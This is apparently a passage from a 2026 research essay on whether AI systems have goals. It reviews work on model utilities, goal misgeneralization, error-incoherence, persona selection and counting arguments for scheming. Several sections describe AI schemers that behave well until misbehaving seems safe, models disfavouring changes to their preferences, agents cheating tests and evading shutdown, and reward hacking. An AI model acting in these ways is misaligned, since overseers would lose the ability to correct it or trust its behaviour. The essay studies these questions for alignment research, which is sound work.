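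Other changes to the questions mattered less. Sclar and colleagues had earlier found that language models are sensitive to superficial features of prompts. Mazeika and colleagues therefore translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded them, changed the labels and placed them after long passages about software. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each model's utilities remained strongly correlated across these versions. However, the correlation across 500 outcomes can be strong even if the model ranks close pairs differently, because most of it may come from pairs that nearly everyone would rank the same way.

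In the most widely discussed result, Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, an "exchange rate" of ten to one, although it may deny this preference if asked directly. They fitted the utility of N lives with a curve of the form a · ln N + b. On this curve, a rate of ten to one means that the gap in utility between the two countries equals the utility added by saving ten times as many people. If the model is not very sensitive to numbers, a small difference between countries produces an enormous exchange rate. The rate may therefore reflect the model's low sensitivity to numbers as much as its preference between nationalities.

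Larger models also assigned lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially when those preferences were strong. One would expect this from Turner's argument about agents guarding their goals, but the researchers caution that it does not show current models actively resisting such changes. Models' free-form answers on related subjects are much less orderly. In an experiment described below, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected.

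### Whether models use the abilities they have

A system can rank outcomes consistently and still do little to bring them about. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities when someone gives them a goal. They object that earlier measures, including the one by MacDermott and colleagues, confuse an unwilling system with an incapable one. Their own measure is

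GD = (average result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

The score is 1 if a model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. With five blocks to choose from, a random tower averages 15 cm and the best one averages 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough that it could average 17.3 cm, but its towers average only 16.6 cm. It beats a random tower by 1.6 cm when it could have beaten it by 2.3 cm, so its score is 1.6 / 2.3, or about 0.7.

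To measure what a model could do, the researchers first gave it parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers built with the errors it made on those parts. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, and ran each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got three readings above 10 cm, taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

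The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. A model that made good use of its abilities when measuring blocks also tended to do so when arranging them into equal towers. Everitt and colleagues infer that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. We would not expect this consistency if a model had only a set of separate habits, although every task involved the same simple world of blocks.

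The low scores are harder to interpret, because a standalone test may underestimate what a model can do, or the model may not see how the parts of a larger task fit together. Arghal and colleagues likewise warn that repeated failure may reflect limited ability. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always understood the approach. But developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stopped measuring early might have been only weakly pursuing the goal of a tall tower, or consistently pursuing both a tall tower and a short answer. Its score could be low in either case, because the score measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

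### Consistent and random mistakes

If a model fails because it is pursuing the wrong goal, it should tend to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers differ from the average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the error-incoherence. The researchers calculated it in several ways, which gave similar trends. In the version that uses squared errors, each answer to a multiple-choice question is a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Some invented behaviours on a question with four options show how it works:

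| Behaviour | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Is right half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the wrong answers | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Is right 90% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers for each task. On every kind of task, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

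Longer questions are usually harder, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Random error made up a much larger share of total error in runs with more reasoning than usual than in shorter ones, although both groups were right about equally often. The same was true of software repairs that took more actions. Differences between questions therefore can't be the whole explanation, but this doesn't show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. A model might reason for longer because its reasoning has already gone wrong. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments aren't enough to establish the paper's conclusion.

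Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion weights, made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. The random share of those errors fell with size on easy questions but stayed the same or rose on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. On the hardest questions, bias shrank faster than variance, so the remaining errors were mostly random.

Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. They expect advanced AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

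### Replies to the hot mess argument

The LessWrong contributor RobertM objected to this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is random, but the error is so small that the random share doesn't show whether the model coherently pursues goals against our interests. A rock always does the same thing, so it counts as perfectly coherent by this measure.

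The last row of the table shows a related problem. All of that model's mistakes are identical, yet the measure classifies 90% of its error as random because the mistake is infrequent. If a model sabotaged one run in a hundred, always in the same way, the measure would classify 99% of its error as random. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR uses the word "incoherence", but "error-incoherence" is less misleading because the number describes only a model's errors, not its behaviour as a whole.

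RobertM also complains that the paper practically assumes away deceptive schemers. A model that was hiding a goal would have no reason to get science questions consistently wrong. An agent that got a program to pass its tests by cheating would have no error by this measure. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had clear targets and little room for a training objective to differ from what people wanted. Where the objective is wrong, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve.

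A commenter on RobertM's critique, apparently one of the paper's authors, agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* is more favourable to the findings but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that systems that optimize a fixed objective form a set of measure zero among all systems that change over time, so a randomly chosen system would almost never be one. But training doesn't choose systems at random. Developers easily build systems that multiply correctly, even though these are also extremely rare among all possible systems. The argument shows that optimization needs an explanation, which training might supply.

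Random error can also hide a consistent tendency without removing it. When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E but the bias did not change. If a system's error were 90% variance and 10% bias, averaging nine answers would make the two equal. They point out that averaging is rarely possible for actions in the world, because one can't usually undo an action and try again. But any other method that reduced the random error would also make the remaining errors more consistent.

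The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that models steadily pursue a task when it is long and difficult, but much less reason to doubt that they have consistent preferences. The formula in *Utility Engineering* allows utilities to vary from one occasion to the next, and a system can have a stable average ranking of outcomes even if its attempts at a hard task fail in many different ways.

### The coin at the end of the level

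Even perfectly consistent behaviour may fit more than one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

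An agent with the goal of reaching the coin and one with the goal of going right would have received the same rewards during training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. It could still avoid enemies and obstacles, so it had not simply lost the ability to play in the new levels.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly increased how often the agent went for it, and more randomization helped further. In those levels, an agent that always ran right would often miss the coin and receive no reward, so the updates could favour pursuing the coin. The levels had already varied a great deal in layout, but this had not helped because the coin was always at the right-hand end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of a level learned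 to find them anywhere.

The agent might have been heading for the wall, rather than trying to "get the coin" or "go right". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But a second part of the network, the critic, had learned during training to estimate how much reward was coming. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

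The researchers also tried to distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one with no goal. In a small grid, they calculated whether some goal explained a policy's moves better than an arbitrary list of moves did. They estimated a probability of over 99.9% that a policy that kept going to where the goal used to be was goal-directed. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorized a single route and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

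A system's behaviour can therefore be consistent enough to show that it is pursuing something without being varied enough to identify what that is. Before anyone moved the coin, the evidence showed only that the agent pursued the coin or something that coincided with it. On the dispositional reading, "it wants the coin" was already false, even though it fit every observation, because of what the agent would have done if the coin had moved.

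Which candidate goal an agent learns can also depend on things other than the reward. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though the reward had not favoured colour over shape. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an algorithm that continued training on levels where the coin had been moved, without any reward information from those levels, and learned to go for the coin. The reward and the behaviour it produced are therefore not enough to predict the goal. One also needs to know what the learning method tends to learn, or to run a test that distinguishes the candidate goals.

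### Which system has the goal

Any goal attributed to the CoinRun agent would clearly belong to that agent. It is less clear what a language model's goal would belong to, because the model can write as many different people, and the same weights can support quite different utility functions. Mazeika and colleagues asked a model to answer their questions as various American politicians. The utilities it gave for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the weights themselves have the goals of all three.

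In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that the familiar goals and values of an AI assistant belong to a character. While learning to predict text, a language model learns to simulate people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They think it may be misleading to attribute goals to the network, but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel.

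Their best evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training has broad effects. Models trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests later produce text expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by treating each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a model initially assigns a helpful Assistant 1,000 times the probability of a malicious one, and a malicious Assistant is 500 times as likely to insert a security flaw. After one example, the odds are two to one that the Assistant is helpful. After a second, they are 250 to one that it is malicious. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would be about equally likely to write it, so the odds would hardly change. This fits the finding that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broader effects.

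If this explanation is right, a character's traits affect behaviour in many contexts, which the simplest account of shards would not predict. Interpretability studies give the explanation some support. Researchers have found features that respond to secrecy or sarcasm in human writing, and adding those features to a model's activations makes the Assistant secretive or sarcastic.

The same idea is a reason to doubt a model's account of its own goals. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a standard example in writing about dangerous AI, so the model probably supplied the goal that a dangerous AI character would have.

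Character could also carry a goal from one conversation to the next, which would answer a question that Goldstein and Levinstein's discussion left open. The task in a prompt belongs to the agent that the prompt sets up and usually ends with the conversation. But if the weights produce much the same Assistant each time, its dispositions can last without any memory of earlier conversations. Replacing the prompt then changes the task but not necessarily the character.

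Marks and colleagues are unsure whether this explanation is complete. They contrast two views of the network behind the Assistant. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. On the other, it is like a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own reasons. Both views predict the same conversations as long as the network stays in character, just as "get the coin" and "go right" predicted the same runs. Behaviour that no plausible character would show could help to tell the two views apart. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 pays attention to graders, but this isn't clearly behaviour of that kind, because a plausible character could care about grades.

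### Whether longer tasks brought steadier pursuit

Agents carry out much longer tasks in 2026 than they did when Soares argued that success at long tasks goes with wanting things. If he is right, they should also have become better at returning to a target after setbacks. Hägele and colleagues agree with part of his reasoning, pointing out that random variation builds up over a long task unless something corrects it. Suppose each step pushes an agent off course by a random amount, typically one unit. After 100 steps with no correction, it will typically be about ten units off. If it removes half of its existing error at every step, it will typically be about 1.2 units off, however long it continues.

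Their finding that longer runs are less consistent compares long and short runs by the same model, so it doesn't contradict Soares, whose claim is about the difference between systems that can finish long tasks and systems that can't. The closest evidence on this is the comparison of Qwen3 models of different sizes, where larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest. This is compatible with his prediction if models become steady on tasks within their ability and remain erratic at the limit of it. But those were exam questions, which don't require a model to recover from obstacles over many hours.

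Everitt and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which a tower of blocks fell down partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that used their abilities more fully on the main tasks were also more likely to rebuild, which supports a general tendency to persist. However, how well a model did the separate parts of a task was not strongly related to how fully it used those abilities on the whole task. GPT-4o, for instance, was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks, but no better than other models when it also had to work out what to build. Ability at short tasks evidently doesn't guarantee persistence at longer ones. This fits Soares's emphasis on long tasks, but gives no reason to think that greater ability always brings persistence.

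These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and none compared successive generations of agents on long projects with unexpected obstacles. To show that an agent had a target of its own, and not only the one in its prompt, researchers would also have to give it many unrelated projects with different targets and find that it kept steering them towards the same outcome beyond those it was assigned.

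## Which alignment problems depend on the disputed terms

Without such an experiment, we can't say whether today's agents have targets of their own. If they don't, some alignment problems make no sense, while others only need rewording. Philosophers of mind asked a similar question around 1990: what would happen to the idea of belief if human memory turned out to work like a neural network?

### A network with no place for a belief

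Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if memory worked like certain networks, beliefs as we ordinarily understand them would not exist. They didn't claim that memory works this way. They thought the argument applied equally to desires, which makes it relevant to goals.

In their view, common sense treats a belief as a separate item with a definite meaning, which can cause behaviour on one occasion and not on another. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Common sense treats desires the same way. Alice may want both to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, but go to the office only to talk to the assistant.

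Their network had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output. They coded 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have gills", as strings of 0s and 1s. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also classified two new sentences correctly, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no part of the second stood for the new sentence. If each belief were a separate item, the second network should have contained one more item than the first. Each answer depends on many weights, which also contribute to many other answers. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's belief about dogs and fur played a part in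 any particular answer.

Some critics replied that the network might store its sentences separately in a way that is hard to notice. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who understands the system can still delete only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but saw no reason to expect one. Researchers have since found structures in some trained networks that come closer to what common sense requires, such as the channels that track the cheese in the maze-solving network.

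Other critics identified a belief with the network's disposition to produce a certain pattern of activations when it receives the sentence expressing that belief. Like a belief, the disposition lasts between uses. Ramsey and colleagues answered that these dispositions can't act separately. Inspector Clouseau might infer that the butler is lying because he knows the hotel is closed, or because he knows the train is out of service, and common sense assumes that there is a fact about which belief led to the inference. The dispositional reading of goals has a similar problem. If two goals would each have led a system to the same action, we can't tell which one produced it just by knowing that the system has both dispositions.

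Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to an earlier step, arguing that a belief may have effects even if no separate part of a network represents it, because something spread over many weights can be a cause. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a single unit with a distinct effect, although its chemical structure may have no special significance in biochemistry. She also cites a simple network, described by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread across the network.

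Egan thinks common sense requires beliefs to be causes, but doesn't require them to be built in any particular way. The philosopher Bogdan goes further and regards common-sense psychology as a practice that people developed for sharing information about one another, rather than an early theory of how the mind works.

If Egan is right, failing to find a goal slot would not show that a network has no goals. It would still undermine any argument that assumes a slot, such as one about what would happen if someone replaced the slot's contents.

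It also matters what people mean when they deny that something exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Richard Rorty's 1965 article seemed to claim both that sensations don't exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. If sensations are brain processes, there is still something to study. Similarly, someone who says that an AI's goals are nothing but patterns in its behaviour has not shown that worries about those patterns are confused.

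### Phlogiston, genes and a test

Some terms, such as "shooting star", outlive the theories that used them. Geneticists kept the word "gene" for what turned out to be stretches of DNA. But chemists gave up phlogiston, a substance they had thought burning releases, because nothing in the new chemistry resembled it. Ramsey and colleagues admit that no general rule separates these cases, so one has to judge how different the old and new things are.

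For alignment, it is more useful to ask what happens to the questions that use the disputed terms. "How much phlogiston does this log contain?" has no answer. But chemists also asked why a candle goes out under a glass jar, which was a good question even though they wrongly answered that the air had taken up all the phlogiston it could hold. The flame goes out because it has used up too much of the oxygen. Questions about heredity changed even less. If two parents each carry one copy of the sickle-cell gene, each child has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies, whatever genes are made of.

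One way to test whether an alignment problem depends on the disputed terms is to restate it without "utility function", "terminal goal" or "optimization target", mentioning only what the training process does, what is inside the network and how the network behaves. If the restated problem still asks a question that has an answer, it doesn't depend on the terms referring to anything. Replacing "terminal goal" with "what the AI ultimately wants" doesn't count, because that phrase may also refer to nothing inside the network.

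| Problem | Rewritten question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an objective that is safe to maximize | Which training signals produce acceptable behaviour, and which scores can a system safely use to choose between options? | Dissolves for networks that maximize nothing, but survives for systems that search for high scores |
| Matching an inner objective to an outer one | If training rewards several patterns of behaviour equally, which will the network follow in new situations? | Survives in behavioural terms |
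| Wireheading | When will a network interfere with the process that rewards it? | Survives in behavioural terms |
| The counting argument for scheming | How likely is training to produce a network that behaves well only until it can safely stop? | The question survives, but people dispute whether counting helps to answer it |
| Resistance to shutdown | Does a system that gets past obstacles also get past people who try to stop it? | Survives in behavioural terms, with weaker conclusions |

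### An objective that is safe to maximize

Much early alignment work looked for a utility function that would have good results even if an extremely powerful agent maximized it. Turner thinks this work often rested on a mistake about reward. He criticizes Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for claiming that reinforcement learning typically creates systems that seek to maximize a reward signal, and for calling the method unpromising for that reason. Developers later used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make language models helpful, and Turner counts it among the best alignment techniques available.

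The formula for updating weights supports part of his criticism, because it uses only the rewards for things the network did. Suppose two reward functions agree about everything a network tries during training, but one would give a million points for disabling the power grid. If the network never tries this, both functions produce the same weights, given the same random choices. A perfect maximizer of the function that rewards disabling the grid would disable it, but the trained network is no more likely to do so than if its developers had used the other function.

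A reward function can therefore be safe to train with even if maximizing it would be unsafe. It still has to correctly score whatever the network does during training, and more capable networks are likely to produce a wider range of behavior.

The original problem remains wherever a system uses a score to choose between options. Belrose and Pope imagined a hospital planner that searched so many plans that it found one its classifier wrongly favoured, and so stopped performing surgery. Byrnes expects future brain-like AGI to act on explicit plans that it wants to carry out. If he is right, designers will have to worry about what those plans aim at, even if no language model today has such a plan. Wei Dai argues that a system of people and AIs could be an optimizer even if none of the AIs is one.

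### Inner and outer objectives

Hubinger and his co-authors divided alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what people want, and inner alignment means getting the network's own objective to match the training objective. Turner argued in 2022 that this division turns one hard problem into two harder ones, because developers would have to write an objective that a clever system couldn't exploit and then get the network to adopt exactly that objective. He thinks a network could learn the right values without either step.

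A mismatch between a model's objective and what its grader rewards is harmful only if it leads to harmful behaviour, so the two don't need to match perfectly. Suppose a grader accepts some programs that pass their tests only by editing the tests, but the programming model it trains always writes working code, even when editing the tests would be easier and would score higher. This is a failure of inner alignment, but the model does just what the developers wanted.

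The rewritten question avoids this problem. Langosco and colleagues answered a question of this kind by moving the coin in CoinRun, and they changed what the agent pursued by varying the coin's position during training. They didn't need to locate an objective inside the agent to do either.

Hubinger's version of inner alignment still has a literal meaning for some networks. The Sokoban network has internal scores that help select its plans, and researchers could check whether these scores match the reward. For a network without such scores, inner alignment can only mean that its behaviour generalizes as its developers hoped.

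### Wireheading and the names of things

Wireheading means taking control of the mechanism that delivers one's reward, as an animal could by stimulating its brain's reward centres through a wire. Turner thinks people would worry much less about this if the number in the update formula had a neutral name instead of "reward". He has similar complaints about "training selects for" and "RL trains agents", because people who use these phrases seem to assume what a network will be like before anyone has investigated it.

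He also thinks the double meaning of "reward hacking" leads people to treat evidence about one kind as evidence about the other. In an OpenAI experiment, a boat in a racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. Training had directly rewarded the circling. People who worry about wireheading usually have in mind a system that decides to alter its reward although training never rewarded it for doing so, and the boat's behavior is little evidence of whether that will happen.

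This criticism improves the question, but the question remains. Turner's forecasts specify observations that would prove him wrong, and the experiments on o3 measured a related tendency. Turner also mentions an argument for reward-seeking that doesn't depend on the word. Human brains learn partly by reinforcement, and people often care to some degree about things closely tied to their reward, so other systems that learn this way might too.

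### The counting argument for scheming

A schemer is an AI that behaves well during training because it plans to gain power later. Carlsmith set out an argument that training will probably produce one. To earn high reward without scheming, a model needs fairly specific goals, such as doing the task. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because almost any such goal gives it a reason to do well in training and avoid modification. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high reward, so training will probably select a schemer.

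Hubinger illustrated this with three Christian figures. A model like Christ has human values itself, so very few such models are possible. A model like Martin Luther follows a text that describes those values, and it could find the text in several ways. A model like Blaise Pascal behaves well only because it expects punishment otherwise. It can have any values, so far more models like Pascal are possible than models like Luther.

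Carlsmith does not accept the argument in this form, because training might favour non-schemers even if there are fewer of them. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up as a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we can explain why training would avoid all of them. He says this reasoning is "not especially principled", but it still influences his view.

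In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope reply with a parody that reaches a false conclusion. A network that generalizes beyond its training data has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorizes the data can do anything on other inputs. There are therefore more ways to memorize than to generalize, so training should produce networks that memorize.

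They work this out for a network that adds two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible sums. In the experiment they discuss, the researchers trained a network on 992 questions. The number of functions that get all 992 right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

which has about 430 million digits. Only one of these functions adds correctly every time, and the share that gets even half the remaining questions right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet networks trained on this problem do generalize. The parody also predicts that larger networks should generalize worse, since they can compute more functions, but they usually generalize better.

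Networks can represent the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding networks for failing on questions outside their training set. The resulting networks did nearly perfectly on the training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training somehow doesn't produce such networks, even though their weights were often close to those of networks it does produce.

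The blogger Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this style of reasoning to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that only a tiny fraction of possible proteins would work, and conclude that nature could not have found working ones by chance. But natural selection doesn't pick proteins at random from all possible ones, and training doesn't pick networks that way either.

### Counting programs instead of functions

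Hubinger replied that it is a mistake to count functions, as the parody does, because many different settings of the weights can compute the same function. He argued for counting the settings, or the programs they correspond to, instead.

Counting functions and counting files can give opposite results, as a small example shows. Suppose a network is a file of 1,000 bits that contains a program, and that any bits the program doesn't need can take any value. A program that adds correctly takes 300 bits, so 700 are free and 2⁷⁰⁰ files contain it. A program that memorizes the training answers takes 800 bits and uses whatever is in the other 200 to answer everything else. There are 2²⁰⁰ files of this kind, and they may compute 2²⁰⁰ different functions. In that case, the memorizing functions outnumber the adding function by 2²⁰⁰ to 1, but the files that add outnumber the files that memorize by 2⁵⁰⁰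 to 1.

A shorter program leaves more bits free, so more files of a given length contain it. Byrnes therefore treats counting and simplicity as two ways of describing the same thing. He applies this to goals by comparing a program that contains the words "The goal is helpfulness" with one that contains only "The goal is" and takes whatever random bits come next as its goal. The second program is simpler to specify, and its goal would almost certainly be something no one wanted.

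We can extend the example to schemers. Suppose that specifying a helpful goal takes 50 bits, which a schemer can leave free because any goal will do. Suppose also that a schemer needs c extra bits of program to work out when misbehaving is safe and to hide its plans until then. The ratio of schemers to helpful networks is

2⁵⁰ / 2ᶜ = 2^(50 − c)

If c is 20, schemers outnumber helpful networks by about a billion to one, and if c is 80, the ratio is reversed. Nobody has measured either number for a real network, so either kind could be more numerous.

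Byrnes argues that c should be small for powerful AGI, because anyone discussing such a system has already assumed that it can make long-term plans and deceive people. The fact that scheming requires these abilities therefore doesn't make it less likely. He grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a schemer must keep track of both the truth and its false story. This counts against scheming if training favours fast programs, though he suspects the effect may be tiny.

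He also explains why the success of ordinary machine learning might not carry over. Developers notice when a network has only memorized its training data, because it gets new questions wrong, but a capable schemer answers new questions correctly for as long as it thinks that serves its plans.

The calculation assumes a goal slot, because it treats the goal as 50 bits that can change while the rest of the program stays the same. Belrose and Pope were criticizing this kind of assumption when they attacked goal realism. They cite the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argues that we may treat possibilities as equally likely only when they are explanatorily fundamental. If goals were more fundamental than behaviour and explained it, we might be allowed to count goals but not behaviours, and the parody would fail. But if a network's behaviour comes from many heuristics, there is no separate list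 of goals to count.

Hubinger says he would be happy to count settings of the weights in real networks, but nobody understands those networks well enough to do it properly. Turner takes this as an admission that the argument has never been made. He concludes that the argument provides almost no evidence that pretraining followed by light reinforcement learning would produce a schemer. Hubinger also considers deception unlikely in models that have only learned to predict text, and is more worried about what comes after pretraining, so they disagree less on this point than they seem to.

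### What weighting leaves for the count to do

A reviewer on LessWrong asked what counting adds to an argument that already weights the possibilities by simplicity. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and gets 600 heads. Nearly every possible value for the coin's bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance of heads is close to 60%, because values far from 60% are improbable, however many there are.

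The reviewer applied this to CoinRun. Many strange policies fit the training levels in which the coin sometimes moved, but the agent learned to go for the coin. Language models also follow instructions in languages that were missing from their instruction training. If the existence of many solutions that fit the training data were a good reason to expect the wrong one, these successes should not happen.

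A defender answered that under any reasonable weighting, the simple generalizations people don't want still greatly outnumber the ones they want. That may be true of human values, which are complicated, but it is less clearly true of something like "do what the user asked", which language models already seem to learn quite well. The reviewer had first given Belrose and Pope's essay a grudging 9 for its point about generalization, but lowered the score to 1 after reading Byrnes's reply.

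*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a LessWrong essay from May 2026, approaches the problem through a puzzle about chords, the straight lines that join two points on a circle. The puzzle is to find the probability that a randomly chosen chord is longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

- If we choose the chord's two ends at random on the circle, the probability is 1/3. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other has to fall on the third of the circle opposite.
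- If we choose a point at random along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the probability is 1/2. The point has to be in the half of the radius nearer the centre.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle, the probability is 1/4. The midpoint has to fall in a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

All three methods choose "at random", so the question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose. According to the essay, a similar problem arises when people picture a vast space of goals with a tiny friendly corner. This picture reduces a complicated mind to a point on a simple map, and areas on that map may be as misleading as the size of Greenland on a Mercator projection.

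A commenter objected that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals, unless somebody builds in very specific information. The essayist called this a counting argument about counting arguments and compared it to counting the sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Very few of those organisms might have legs, but natural selection produced legs again and again. We don't know how hard it is to design training that reliably produces systems that leave people alive.

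The writer conceded that counting provides some evidence, which Belrose and Pope deny, but thought a counting argument should count for less the further it is from how developers train these systems. This seems right to me only as a statement about priors, meaning where to start before looking at evidence. Developers build in very specific information through human text and feedback, and the dispute is about how that information affects the trained system.

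The rewritten question about scheming is whether training produces networks that behave differently once they judge that misbehaving is safe. That question has an answer even if those networks have no terminal goal. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument isn't enough to support such a low figure, because an invalid argument for a conclusion is not evidence against it. A commenter pointed out that job-seekers and politicians often misrepresent their motives to get selected, which is a reason to take the scheming hypothesis seriously that doesn't depend on the counting argument.

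Belrose and Pope do offer some evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it sees subtle signs that it could escape. But language models already respond very differently to prompts that differ by a single word, such as "not", so this tendency can't rule out scheming.

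The answer affects what researchers should work on. Turner notes that much interpretability research aims to catch deceptive systems, and that some safety proposals rule out using AIs to train other AIs because the AIs might conspire. If schemers are unlikely, developers can rely more on ordinary experiments, because a model's behaviour in tests is better evidence of its behaviour elsewhere. He still wants developers to test for scheming, and governments to have specific countermeasures ready in case anyone observes an AI seeking power on its own.

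### Resistance to shutdown

The usual argument about shutdown assumes that an AI has a terminal goal. An AI can't achieve its goal if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on, whatever the goal is. If networks have no terminal goals, this argument doesn't apply to them.

Soares's version doesn't need one, because it concerns any system that wants something in the behaviourist sense and might treat people who try to switch it off like any other obstacle. Researchers can test this by giving an agent a long task, trying to stop it halfway and recording what it does. However, an agent that recognizes the test may behave differently when someone really tries to stop it.

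Turner accepts much of what this version requires. In his exchange with Wei Dai, he said he believes that people will eventually have AIs that act autonomously to achieve certain tasks, but not that those AIs will have the specific internal structure that classic alignment theory describes. He thinks people confuse these two claims. He also worries about people turning AIs into agents and instructing them to complete large projects. Soares's argument depends on the first claim and on the disputed step from getting past obstacles in general to getting past people's objections.

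The behavioural version supports weaker conclusions. If an AI had a terminal goal that it could always pursue further, it would have a reason to resist shutdown at any time, and to fake acceptance if developers tried to train the resistance away. A tendency to get past obstacles during a task implies neither. A coding agent that evades shutdown halfway through a repair has no obvious reason to do so once the repair is finished. Developers could also reward agents for stopping when asked, but they would then need to know whether the agents would still stop in situations the training had not covered. Rewriting the problem of inner alignment leaves the same question about generalization.
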